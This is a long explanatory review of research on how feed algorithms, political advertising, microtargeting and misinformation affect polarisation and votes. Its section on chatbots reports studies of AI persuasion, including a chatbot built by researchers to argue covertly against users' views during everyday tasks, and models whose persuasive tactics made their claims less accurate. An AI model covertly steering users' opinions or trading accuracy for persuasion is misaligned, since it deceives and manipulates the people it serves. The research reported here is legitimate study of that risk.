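Although the study had 4,965 participants, the whole "switch on" result rests on the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. These people had chosen to leave X's default, and they were older, whiter, better educated and more interested in hard news than the others. The researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the difference between switching on and switching off remained. But they accept that they could not reweight for unmeasured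 traits, such as a desire for control. A person who dislikes having software choose their reading may respond differently when paid to put up with it. Random assignment shows that the algorithm caused the shift among these 1,206 people, but not that it once had the same effect on the other three-quarters.

The evidence on followed accounts is even weaker. It comes from only 556 of the people who had started on the chronological feed, and a gap of 3.7 percentage points in the share following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so people may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already shifted. An experiment could test this by having long-standing users switch off the algorithm and unfollow the accounts it had recommended.

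X can also change its algorithm at any time, as it did in August 2026 when it changed the weight on replies, so the experiment's results from one summer may not hold for later versions of the feed. Gauthier and colleagues think the effects are probably smaller for people who use X less often than their participants did.

### Turning partisan hostility down and up

Algorithmic and chronological feeds differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference caused a change in attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of post. They listed eight attitudes that other researchers regard as threats to democracy, including dislike of the other party's supporters, approval of partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and refusal to accept facts that suit the other side. They used a language model to assess each political post as it arrived, and counted a post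 as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer. The researchers accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Recruitment ran from 7 July to 14 August 2024, when a gunman shot at Trump and Joe Biden gave up his candidacy. During three days with no changes to the feed, 32% of the posts that participants saw were political, and about a third of those, or roughly a tenth of the feed, were hostile.

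For the next seven days, the extension changed the feeds of the treatment groups in two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the feeds of other participants on the same side of politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

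People who saw fewer hostile posts then rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.1. People who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.8. Both intervals only just exclude zero. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because chance would have had to produce a misleading result in the predicted direction in two separate random assignments. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

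The extension also placed short questions in the feed for people to answer while scrolling. Those shown fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, by 5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale, and those shown more reported increases of about the same size. These differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly. People's feelings about the other party still differed in that survey, but it came only a day after the changes ended, and nobody knows how the effect would have developed over a month.

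Participants were less able to work out what the researchers wanted than they would have been in a deactivation study. About 74% said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their use of X, and others guessed at changes that hadn't happened.

Puzzlingly, cutting hostile posts by 91% had about as large an effect as increasing them by 23%. Each inserted post may have had a stronger effect, since the extension drew them from the 100 most hostile available, or the first few hostile posts of the day may cause most of the harm. The intervals are also wide enough that the two true effects could be quite different. A platform would need to know which explanation is right before deciding how many hostile posts to demote.

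The academics working with Meta had declined to add like-minded posts to people's feeds, but Piccardi and colleagues showed people more of the material they suspected was harmful. They argued that this added no new risk, because the posts were already circulating on X and the platform reorders feeds anyway. Showing people more of it also provided the best available evidence that more hostility in a feed makes people more hostile, which an experiment that only removes posts can't show.

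*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* appeared in *Science* in 2025. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the study took place during a highly polarised campaign and that its bearing on how people vote is unknown.

### Five new rankings at once

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used the same technique on a larger scale. The researchers held a contest for new ranking algorithms that might benefit users, and a panel of experts chose three of the entries. The researchers added two of their own that used software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which paid part of the cost of those two. Ceren Budak, who led the sceptical review of misinformation's harms, helped design the study.

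A browser extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit, a network of discussion forums, between September 2024 and February 2025. The 9,386 participants were split into six groups. Five groups each saw a different ranking, and a control group kept the platforms' own order. The table shows the effect of each ranking on affective polarisation, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

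| Ranking | What it did | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
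| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) |

The affective polarisation score combined warmth towards each party's voters with comfort with having friends among them. On warmth alone, the gap between participants' own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The interval for this change runs from about −3.0 to +0.1, so it just includes zero. Participants seemed to feel a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant on its own.

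Support for partisan violence did not fall. The estimate was a rise of 0.02 SD, and the interval (−0.015 to 0.055) rules out all but a tiny reduction. Empathy, well-being, knowledge of the news and beliefs about how much violence the other side supports didn't change either. Even the ranking that added news left people no better informed, so the fall in polarisation it produced probably didn't come from what people learned in the articles.

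Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly under the new rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. They spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers say they don't know why the platforms differed. The result on X shows that a feed can become less polarising without users spending less time on it, which may be the finding that matters most to companies.

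### Desktops, drop-outs and pooled results

To qualify, participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. The extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined, although half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The researchers therefore probably could not change most of what participants saw.

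This is one reason the organisers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. They also expect that people who become less polarised would share less polarising material, and that politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to the new ranking. These effects are plausible, but no experiment on a few thousand scattered users can test them. The organisers now plan to offer such rankings to users of Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed.

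Much of the effect may also depend on people's use of X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the changes began, the effect on polarisation fell to −0.015 SD and was no longer significant. The smaller sample could explain this, because the two estimates are well within each other's margins of error.

The study lost people at every stage. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for a week. Only 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025, although the plan had allowed for up to 12,000. The losses don't seem to have made the treatment and control groups different. Nobody's feed changed in the first 14 days, so the people who left in the first week can't have left because of a new ranking. Later, the treatment and control groups answered surveys at almost identical rates, 53.7% and 53.4%.

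"Six months" is also the length of the whole study, and nobody used a changed feed for that long. The two bridging rankings started on 6 September and the other three a month later, with their changes to Facebook delayed until 21 October. By the final survey, people had used the new feeds for about three to four and a half months. That is still much longer than Piccardi's seven days, and long enough for novelty to wear off.

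The main result pools all five rankings, as the researchers had specified in advance. Pooling gives a more precise answer to the broad question of whether sensible changes to a feed can reduce polarisation at all. But a platform has to choose a particular ranking, and the study doesn't show which is best. The interval for Add News overlaps with those of the rankings that had no significant effect.

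The agreement among all five estimates, which encourages the organisers, is weaker evidence than it seems because every ranking was compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarised by chance, all five rankings would look better by comparison.

The pooled effect could also be luck. With ten independent outcomes and no true effects, at least one would look this strong about one time in five, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports no correction of the kind that ruled out the Trump result in the 2020 deactivation study. A real effect is more plausible because the rankings were mostly designed to change polarisation, and the estimate is close to what Levy found on Facebook. This small effect is probably real, but the experiment needs repeating.

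### Why these results differ from Meta's

These experiments conflict less than they seem to with the null results from Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Removing the algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes on Meta's platforms or on X. Neither the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook nor the one by Nyhan and colleagues could have ruled out an effect as small as that of the five new rankings, 0.027 SD.

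The remaining differences have several possible causes, and no experiment has separated them. The most obvious is that the researchers altered different things. The Meta experiments changed feeds without regard to what posts said, whereas the extensions judged the text of each post. Facebook's chronological feed reduced the uncivil share of the feed by only 1.4 percentage points, while Piccardi's extension removed hostile posts that had made up about a tenth of the feed. That change was roughly seven times as large, although the two studies defined such content differently.

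The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Political posts made up 13.5% of the standard feed in the Facebook experiments, about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw on X, and nearly half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier's team collected. Any change in how a platform ranks political posts will have a larger effect where they make up more of the feed.

Timing probably mattered too. Meta's emergency measures may have left less for a new feed to improve, and the presidential campaign may have overwhelmed any remaining effect. The X experiment, run in the quieter summer of 2023, fits this explanation, but the five new rankings ran through the 2024 campaign and still had a small effect.

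The choice of outcome matters most for the X experiment, which found no effect on affective polarisation, in agreement with Meta's null results. The opinions it shifted were about matters in the news, such as the investigations into Trump, on which people may not yet have settled views. Feelings about the two parties form over many years, so a study that measures only those feelings could miss an effect on opinions about current events.

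Finally, the Meta experiments had no group like the 1,206 people on X who had not been using the algorithm. If an algorithm has most of its effect when people first use it, a study of long-standing users will miss that effect, however large it was. Gauthier and colleagues call for experiments that switch the algorithm on at other platforms, which would show whether Facebook's null results also hold for people new to its algorithm.

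## Testing political advertisements and targeting

Political advertising is easier to test than a whole feed, because an advertiser chooses its audience and can leave some people out at random. Public debate often confuses two questions. One is whether online advertisements change votes or turnout at all. The other is whether fitting the message to the person who sees it, known as microtargeting, works better than showing everyone the same good advertisement. If an advertisement has a tiny effect, tailoring could double that effect and still influence almost nobody.

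### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Much of the fear of microtargeting comes from Cambridge Analytica, which told campaigns it could predict voters' personalities and aim messages accordingly. In its marketing material, the company claimed to have more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults.

The personality data came largely from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, whose Facebook app with a personality quiz was used by about 300,000 people. Facebook allowed apps at the time to collect data on users' friends, so Kogan's app gathered information on up to 87 million people. He found how quiz scores correlated with the pages people liked, and used this to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz. His company sold the results for about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica's parent firm.

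Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the firm's computers and tried to reconstruct what it had done. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the firm had used mostly standard methods and free software. The claim of 5,000 data points appeared exaggerated. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and internal messages showed that staff also doubted them. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in 2016, but it could not determine which data, or in which part of a campaign. It found that the firm was not involved in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

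The inquiries had gaps. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee on disinformation objected that the letter answered a narrow set of questions and ignored reports that the Trump campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting. The US Senate's Intelligence Committee never obtained the firm's internal communications, which the British authorities had seized. Elizabeth Denham, who led the ICO, told MPs in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the senators had not asked her office for them. Even complete records would have shown only what the firm sent and to whom. Testing whether the messages changed anyone's vote requires an experiment, and nobody ran one on that campaign.

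### Why viewers differ from non-viewers

Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't is again subject to selection bias. The campaign targets its own supporters, and the platform's auction then favours the people most likely to engage, so most people who see a "remember to vote" advertisement would have voted anyway. Meta's records from 2020 show that Facebook users who had voted in 2016 saw more political advertisements than those who hadn't, and that people who had made up their minds saw more than undecided voters.

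The error can also make advertising look more harmful than it is. PsyPost describes a study in which Kim and colleagues logged the advertisements people received, matched those people to voting records, and found lower turnout among those who received messages designed to discourage voting. If the anonymous sponsors targeted people they already expected to stay at home, turnout would be lower among recipients even if the messages had no effect.

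Random assignment solves the problem. An advertiser can leave a random group of voters off the lists it uploads, so that the two groups differ only in whether they can see its messages. A platform can remove all political advertisements from randomly chosen feeds, which tests the combined effect of every campaign's advertising on that platform. Because the ballot is secret, neither method shows how a person voted. Researchers either ask people, or buy advertisements in randomly chosen districts and compare the official results with those in the other districts.

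### Six weeks without political advertisements

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal experiment from Meta's 2020 project with outside academics. It covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. From 24 September to 3 November, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of a random part of each sample with other advertisements. For another group on Facebook, Meta removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as uploaded lists of names, visitors to their websites, and "lookalikes" of either. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study concerned advertising.

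Facebook users in the control group, who had normal feeds, saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, although half saw about nine or fewer and the top 1% saw at least 175. Most presidential advertisements went to supporters of the candidate's party, and independents saw the fewest. Of these advertisements, 46% asked for donations, 26% tried to persuade and 17% collected people's details. Campaigns would not have spent their money this way if their main aim online had been to win over undecided voters.

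Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, including polarisation, knowledge, turnout and vote choice. The data rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on polarisation, knowledge, participation and belief that the election was legitimate. The survey data also rule out effects on turnout larger than about 0.7 percentage points. Estimates from official voting records are less precise. Among the two parties' supporters on Facebook, seeing the advertisements could have lowered turnout by as much as 3.2 points or raised it by as much as 1.3.

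One apparent effect was that people who lost only the list-targeted advertisements voted slightly more for Trump, by 0.027 on the deactivation study's scale from −1 to 1. Allcott and colleagues think this was chance. It was not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes, people who lost all political advertisements did not shift this way, and it came mainly from users who would have seen few advertisements anyway.

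Democrats saw mostly Democratic advertisements and Republicans mostly Republican ones, so an average across all voters could hide movements in opposite directions. The team therefore also calculated how far the advertisements moved people towards their own party's candidate. The estimate was 0.020 on the same scale, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. At the average price of about $25 per thousand views, that comes to 14 net votes per $1,000 spent, with an interval from −1 to 30. Turning an opponent's vote into one's own counts as two net votes. An earlier study of television advertisements estimated about six net votes per $1,000. The experiment's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the advertisements were a waste of money or a bargain.

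The study also covers only the last six weeks of a presidential race, when most people had already chosen a candidate. Advertising may have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or in elections that voters hear less about.

### Holding out 288,000 voters

Campaign consultants have long complained that experiments on advertising show people too few advertisements to matter. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on advertisements against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. It aimed them at people whom its models rated as persuadable and not very interested in politics. The researchers compared the turnout of 1.7 million people on its target list with that of about 288,000 similar people whom Acronym had randomly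 excluded from the advertising. Facebook could match about 60% of the target list to accounts, and the matched people were shown advertisements an average of 754 times each.

Overall, the campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. But turnout rose by 0.4 points among people modelled as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those modelled as leaning towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points has an interval from almost zero to 1.4.

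The evidence for that split is fairly weak. The team had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the sample, so it used modelled scores of support for Trump instead. It made this change after seeing data on early voting but before seeing the final turnout figures. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reran the analysis and found the same split. With a machine-learning method, they also found a significant effect on average turnout, which they attributed to the method.

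If the split is real, it matters for more than Biden's margin, because discouraging the other side's voters is closer to a harm than winning them over. The data can't show whether Trump leaners stayed home because they came to think worse of him or because they lost enthusiasm for politics. The effect was also expensive. Acronym spent about $2.70 for each person on its list. If it spent evenly, it spent $2,700 on every 1,000 Biden leaners and produced four extra voters, at roughly $670 each. Some of those four may have voted for Trump.

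Advertising meant only to increase participation has done no better. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials, two of them run with advocacy organisations, that encouraged people from under-registered groups to register. The advertisements reached many people and engagement was fairly high, but registrations didn't measurably rise.

### Counting votes in Berlin

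Unlike the two large American experiments, a field test in the 2016 Berlin state election had official data on vote choice. The political scientist Anselm Hager randomised Facebook and Google advertisements for the CDU, Germany's main centre-right party, across 189 postal districts and compared the results. Allcott and colleagues converted his estimate and those of similar studies to a common scale, and the intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

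| Experiment | What it advertised | Votes gained per 1,000 views (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 (Meta) | All presidential advertising | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) |
| Berlin, 2016 | The CDU | 0.92 (−0.37 to 2.20) |
| Florida, 2018 | Democratic candidates | −0.38 (−16 to 15) |
| Mexico, 2018 | Facts about the sitting party's record | 23 (−5 to 51) |

The Berlin estimate is positive but could easily be due to chance. The Florida test, with 853 voting precincts, was too imprecise to support a conclusion. The Mexican estimate is by far the largest, and it is the only one in the table for advertisements that told voters how their local government had performed. Although it is very uncertain, it is a reason not to apply American results to elections where voters know less about the candidates.

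### What a campaign gets for its money

Some invented numbers show why results like these can disappoint the alarmed and still interest a campaign manager. A campaign has $1 million. Advertisements cost $25 per thousand views, and it shows each person 40 of them, so it pays $1 a head and reaches a million people. If 5 in every 1,000 vote for its candidate who otherwise would not have, the effect is 0.5 percentage points:

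1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 votes, at $200 each

That could decide a close state, but the other side is advertising too, so the campaign may only be cancelling out its rival's gains.

An effect of this size is very hard to detect. If half of each group supported the candidate, a researcher would need about 160,000 people in the treatment group and as many in the control group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point difference. Knowing how people voted last time would reduce the number needed, but few experiments are anywhere near that large.

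### Does tailoring add anything?

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, copied the way a campaign tests its messages. They randomly assigned more than 23,000 Americans in an online survey either to a control group or to watch one video advertisement, which supported an immigration bill or a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). A machine-learning model then estimated which advertisement worked best on which sort of person. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, one the model had picked for them, or none.

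Choosing each person's advertisement by a single trait, such as party, was 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the advertisement that performed best overall. Adding more traits, such as age and moral values, brought no further gain. The benefit of targeting varied a lot between the two policies. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting was often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". In a second experiment, the campaign could aim at a different attitude in each person. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, this targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement.

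Language models remove the limit on how many versions of a message a campaign can afford to write. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write persuasive messages using each reader's real traits, the wrong traits or none. On average, the messages based on real traits persuaded people no better than the best generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, again with no clear gain from tailoring.

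The best evidence for a method like Cambridge Analytica's comes from *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024). Across four studies, people found advertisements slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. In a simulation, matching persuaded about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. But participants rated how persuasive an advertisement seemed, and an advertisement that seems persuasive may not change a vote. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reports that tailored messages remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warning appeared.

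The largest test of tailoring is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Personalising the conversation added 0.43 percentage points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to effects that were typically around 10 points, an increase of roughly 5%.

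In the invented campaign, the manager might spend $200,000 of the $1 million on data and testing, leaving enough to reach 800,000 people. If tailoring raised the effect by 70%, the campaign would gain 6,800 votes, compared with 5,000 without tailoring. If tailoring raised the effect by only 5%, the campaign would gain 4,200 votes, 800 fewer than without it.

### Chatbots, and the difference between a survey and a feed

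In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' persuasive effect remained a month later. Telling the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so they could cause harm by spreading false beliefs.

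Newer AI models are more persuasive than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI also got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so the many experiments that measure only attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

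Nearly all of these participants were paid for their attention. In a survey, everyone assigned to a message receives it, usually without hearing the other side, and answers questions minutes later. In a feed, people often scroll past. About 1% of Acronym's promoted news stories drew a click, and only 53% of its videos played for at least two seconds. Suppose a message moves opinion by 4 points in a survey. If a quarter of the people it reaches in a feed take it in, and 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, its average effect on the people it reaches is 0.4 points by then.

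A field experiment published in November 2026 compared covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use with open persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. They picked that policy because few Americans hold firm views on it. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

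Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with an interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. If these effects are converted to votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert effect was smaller partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treatment group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the covert effect, to 0.068 SD, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open conversation. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation,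 because participants answered questions straight after it, while the effects of the covert arguments had often had weeks to fade.

Participants whose chatbot had covertly argued against their views also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted larger effects would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and more users would notice. However, Velez and colleagues had told their chatbot to be restrained and had not trained it specially to persuade, so a determined company might do better.

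Cost comparisons also depend on whether people will listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning. They doubt that campaigns can yet get enough voters into these conversations for the difference to matter much. Campaigns reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which are closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. But voters can ignore text messages, so a fair test would have to count those who do.

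## What false and foreign-sponsored posts do to beliefs and votes

Researchers can take falsehoods away from people, as the WhatsApp experiment in Brazil did, but they can't ethically feed falsehoods to random voters for months. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, accept that the most valid test of a foreign influence campaign would be to send out messages like its own, and reject the idea as highly unethical. Estimates of the harm therefore usually multiply two numbers that researchers measure separately:

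total effect = number of exposures × effect per exposure

The number of exposures comes from platform data, web tracking or surveys. The effect per exposure comes from experiments that show people a message and question them afterwards. If nobody has run such an experiment, researchers use a figure for a similar message. An error in either number makes the total wrong by the same proportion.

### Fake news in 2016

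After Trump's victory, several commentators suggested that he would have lost without fake news. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017), the economists Allcott and Gentzkow, who later ran the American deactivation studies, worked out how persuasive the stories would have needed to be for this to be true. They collected 156 false election stories from two fact-checking sites and a BuzzFeed list. Facebook users had shared the 115 stories favouring Trump 30 million times and the 41 favouring Clinton 7.6 million times. Facebook's data on views were not public, so they estimated exposure in three ways.

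| Basis of the estimate | Stories per American adult |
|---|---|
| Facebook shares, assuming 20 visits per share (a deliberately high ratio) | About 3 |
| Visits to 65 fake-news sites in the month around the election | 0.64 |
| Headlines that people remembered, corrected for false memories | 1.14 |

The estimate based on memory comes from a survey of 1,208 adults a few weeks after the vote. About 15% recalled seeing a typical false headline, but about 14% recalled headlines that the researchers invented for the survey, which nobody could have seen. The gap, 1.2 percentage points before rounding, is the share who saw a false story and remembered it. The average false story in the survey had 386,000 shares, so each million shares produced about 0.03 remembered stories per adult, and 38 million shares produced 1.14. The gap could have been as large as 2.9 points, which would mean nearly three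 remembered stories per adult.

They took the effect per exposure from an estimate that one extra television campaign advertisement changes vote shares by about 0.02 points. If a fake story was as persuasive as an advertisement, the total effect is 1.14 × 0.02, or about 0.02 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. To explain that result, a story would have had to be about 17 times as persuasive as an advertisement, even if every story had favoured him and every vote he gained had come from Clinton, so that each counted twice in the margin.

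That is conceivable. Allcott and Gentzkow point out that the false story that the Pope had endorsed Trump, which was shared more than a million times, would surprise a voter far more than an ordinary advertisement. Their calculation also leaves out people who saw a headline in their feed and never clicked. If people saw ten headlines for every story they read (an invented ratio), and a headline alone worked as well as an advertisement, the effect on the vote margin would be about 0.46 percentage points, more than half of Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin.

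Other omissions would make the calculation overstate the effect. It counts stories whether or not the reader believed them, and it ignores how many pro-Trump stories went to people already voting for Trump. In the survey, Democrats and Republicans were about 15 points more likely to believe a headline that suited their side, and late deciders showed less of this bias. Allcott and Gentzkow decline to say whether fake news decided the election. Their figures make that unlikely, but the figures rest on a persuasion estimate from television.

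### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand improved on this in a 2024 paper in *Science* by measuring how persuasive the same kind of content was as the content whose views they counted. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes randomised experiments in which they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some true and some false, and asked whether they intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Other people rated the headlines. The best predictor of a fall in intentions was how strongly a headline implied that the vaccine damaged people's health, whether or not the headline was true.

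The team then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied the prediction by the link's views. The links drew 2.7 billion views. Those that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as false drew 8.7 million, or 0.3%.

According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, seeing a false claim about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Links that fact-checkers had flagged averaged 0.037 views for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. Multiplying the two figures gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about the vaccine had a smaller effect per view, but people viewed them hundreds of millions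 of times. They lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged links. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together.

For this one subject, the study provides a count of views for stories that are accurate but misleading, which has been missing from the wider argument over misinformation. Budak and colleagues are right that flagged falsehoods reached few people, and Ecker and colleagues are right that a broader definition changes the answer, in this case by a factor of 46.

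### What could break the estimate

Allen and her colleagues calculated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical stories. A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people means 5.3 million fewer people intending to get the vaccine, so the researchers presumably allowed for people who don't act on what they tell a survey. Their estimate also depends on other assumptions.

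The estimate assumes that a headline works as well on people scrolling through a feed as it does in a survey, and that the effect lasts. Someone who saw the *Tribune* story in January might not have been eligible for a vaccine until April, and by then might have heard from a doctor, an employer and several vaccinated relatives. If we apply the invented discounts used earlier for advertisements, in which a quarter of people take in a message and 40% of the effect survives, 2.28 points becomes 0.23, or about half a million people.

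Those discounts do not change the ratio of 46 if they apply equally to flagged and unflagged stories, but repetition could lower it. The average user had about 12 views of vaccine links in the three months, and adding up effects per view assumes that the fifth frightening headline has as much effect as the first. If later headlines have less effect, the total for unflagged stories shrinks, while the total for flagged stories, which most people never saw, hardly changes. The ratio would still have to fall below 1 for flagged falsehoods to have the larger total effect.

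VaccineNation notes that the data cover only links. Videos, photographs and text posted directly on Facebook are missing, so the real total may be higher. The result is harder to apply to elections, because most people in early 2021 had never had to form a view about these vaccines, whereas most voters in a presidential race have backed the same party for years.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that bought targeted advertisements in 2016, also ran thousands of Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. YouGov interviewed them in April and again just before the vote, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected every post from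 the accounts these people followed over eight months, 1.2 billion in all, and used a list that Twitter had released to pick out the Russian ones. They know which posts were available in each person's feed but not which ones the person saw, so their figures overstate exposure.

Scaling up to the whole country gives about 32 million Americans who could have seen at least one Russian post, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median user had none in their feed in any week of that month. Most Russian posts reached users through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

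Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Whether the company wanted to win votes for Trump or discourage Clinton's supporters, its posts on Twitter mostly reached people who had already decided to vote for him and barely reached her supporters.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed more between the surveys. They found no meaningful relationship with views on eight policy issues, with how far apart people thought the candidates were, or with votes. They estimated the effect on support for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

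That upper limit means that at most about 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Clinton to Trump on balance. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so this would be 0.16% of adults, enough to move the margin by about a third of a point. That is less than Trump's margin in Wisconsin but more than his 0.23 points in Michigan, and losing Michigan alone would not have cost him the presidency. The data therefore make it unlikely that the Twitter posts decided the election, as long as the model has dealt with selection. It may not have, because people were not assigned to see the posts at random.

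The study is much less sensitive for attitudes. It could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 SD for 17 of its 18 measures. In the deactivation studies, five weeks away from Facebook moved affective polarisation by about 0.03 SD, and this study could not have detected an effect of that size.

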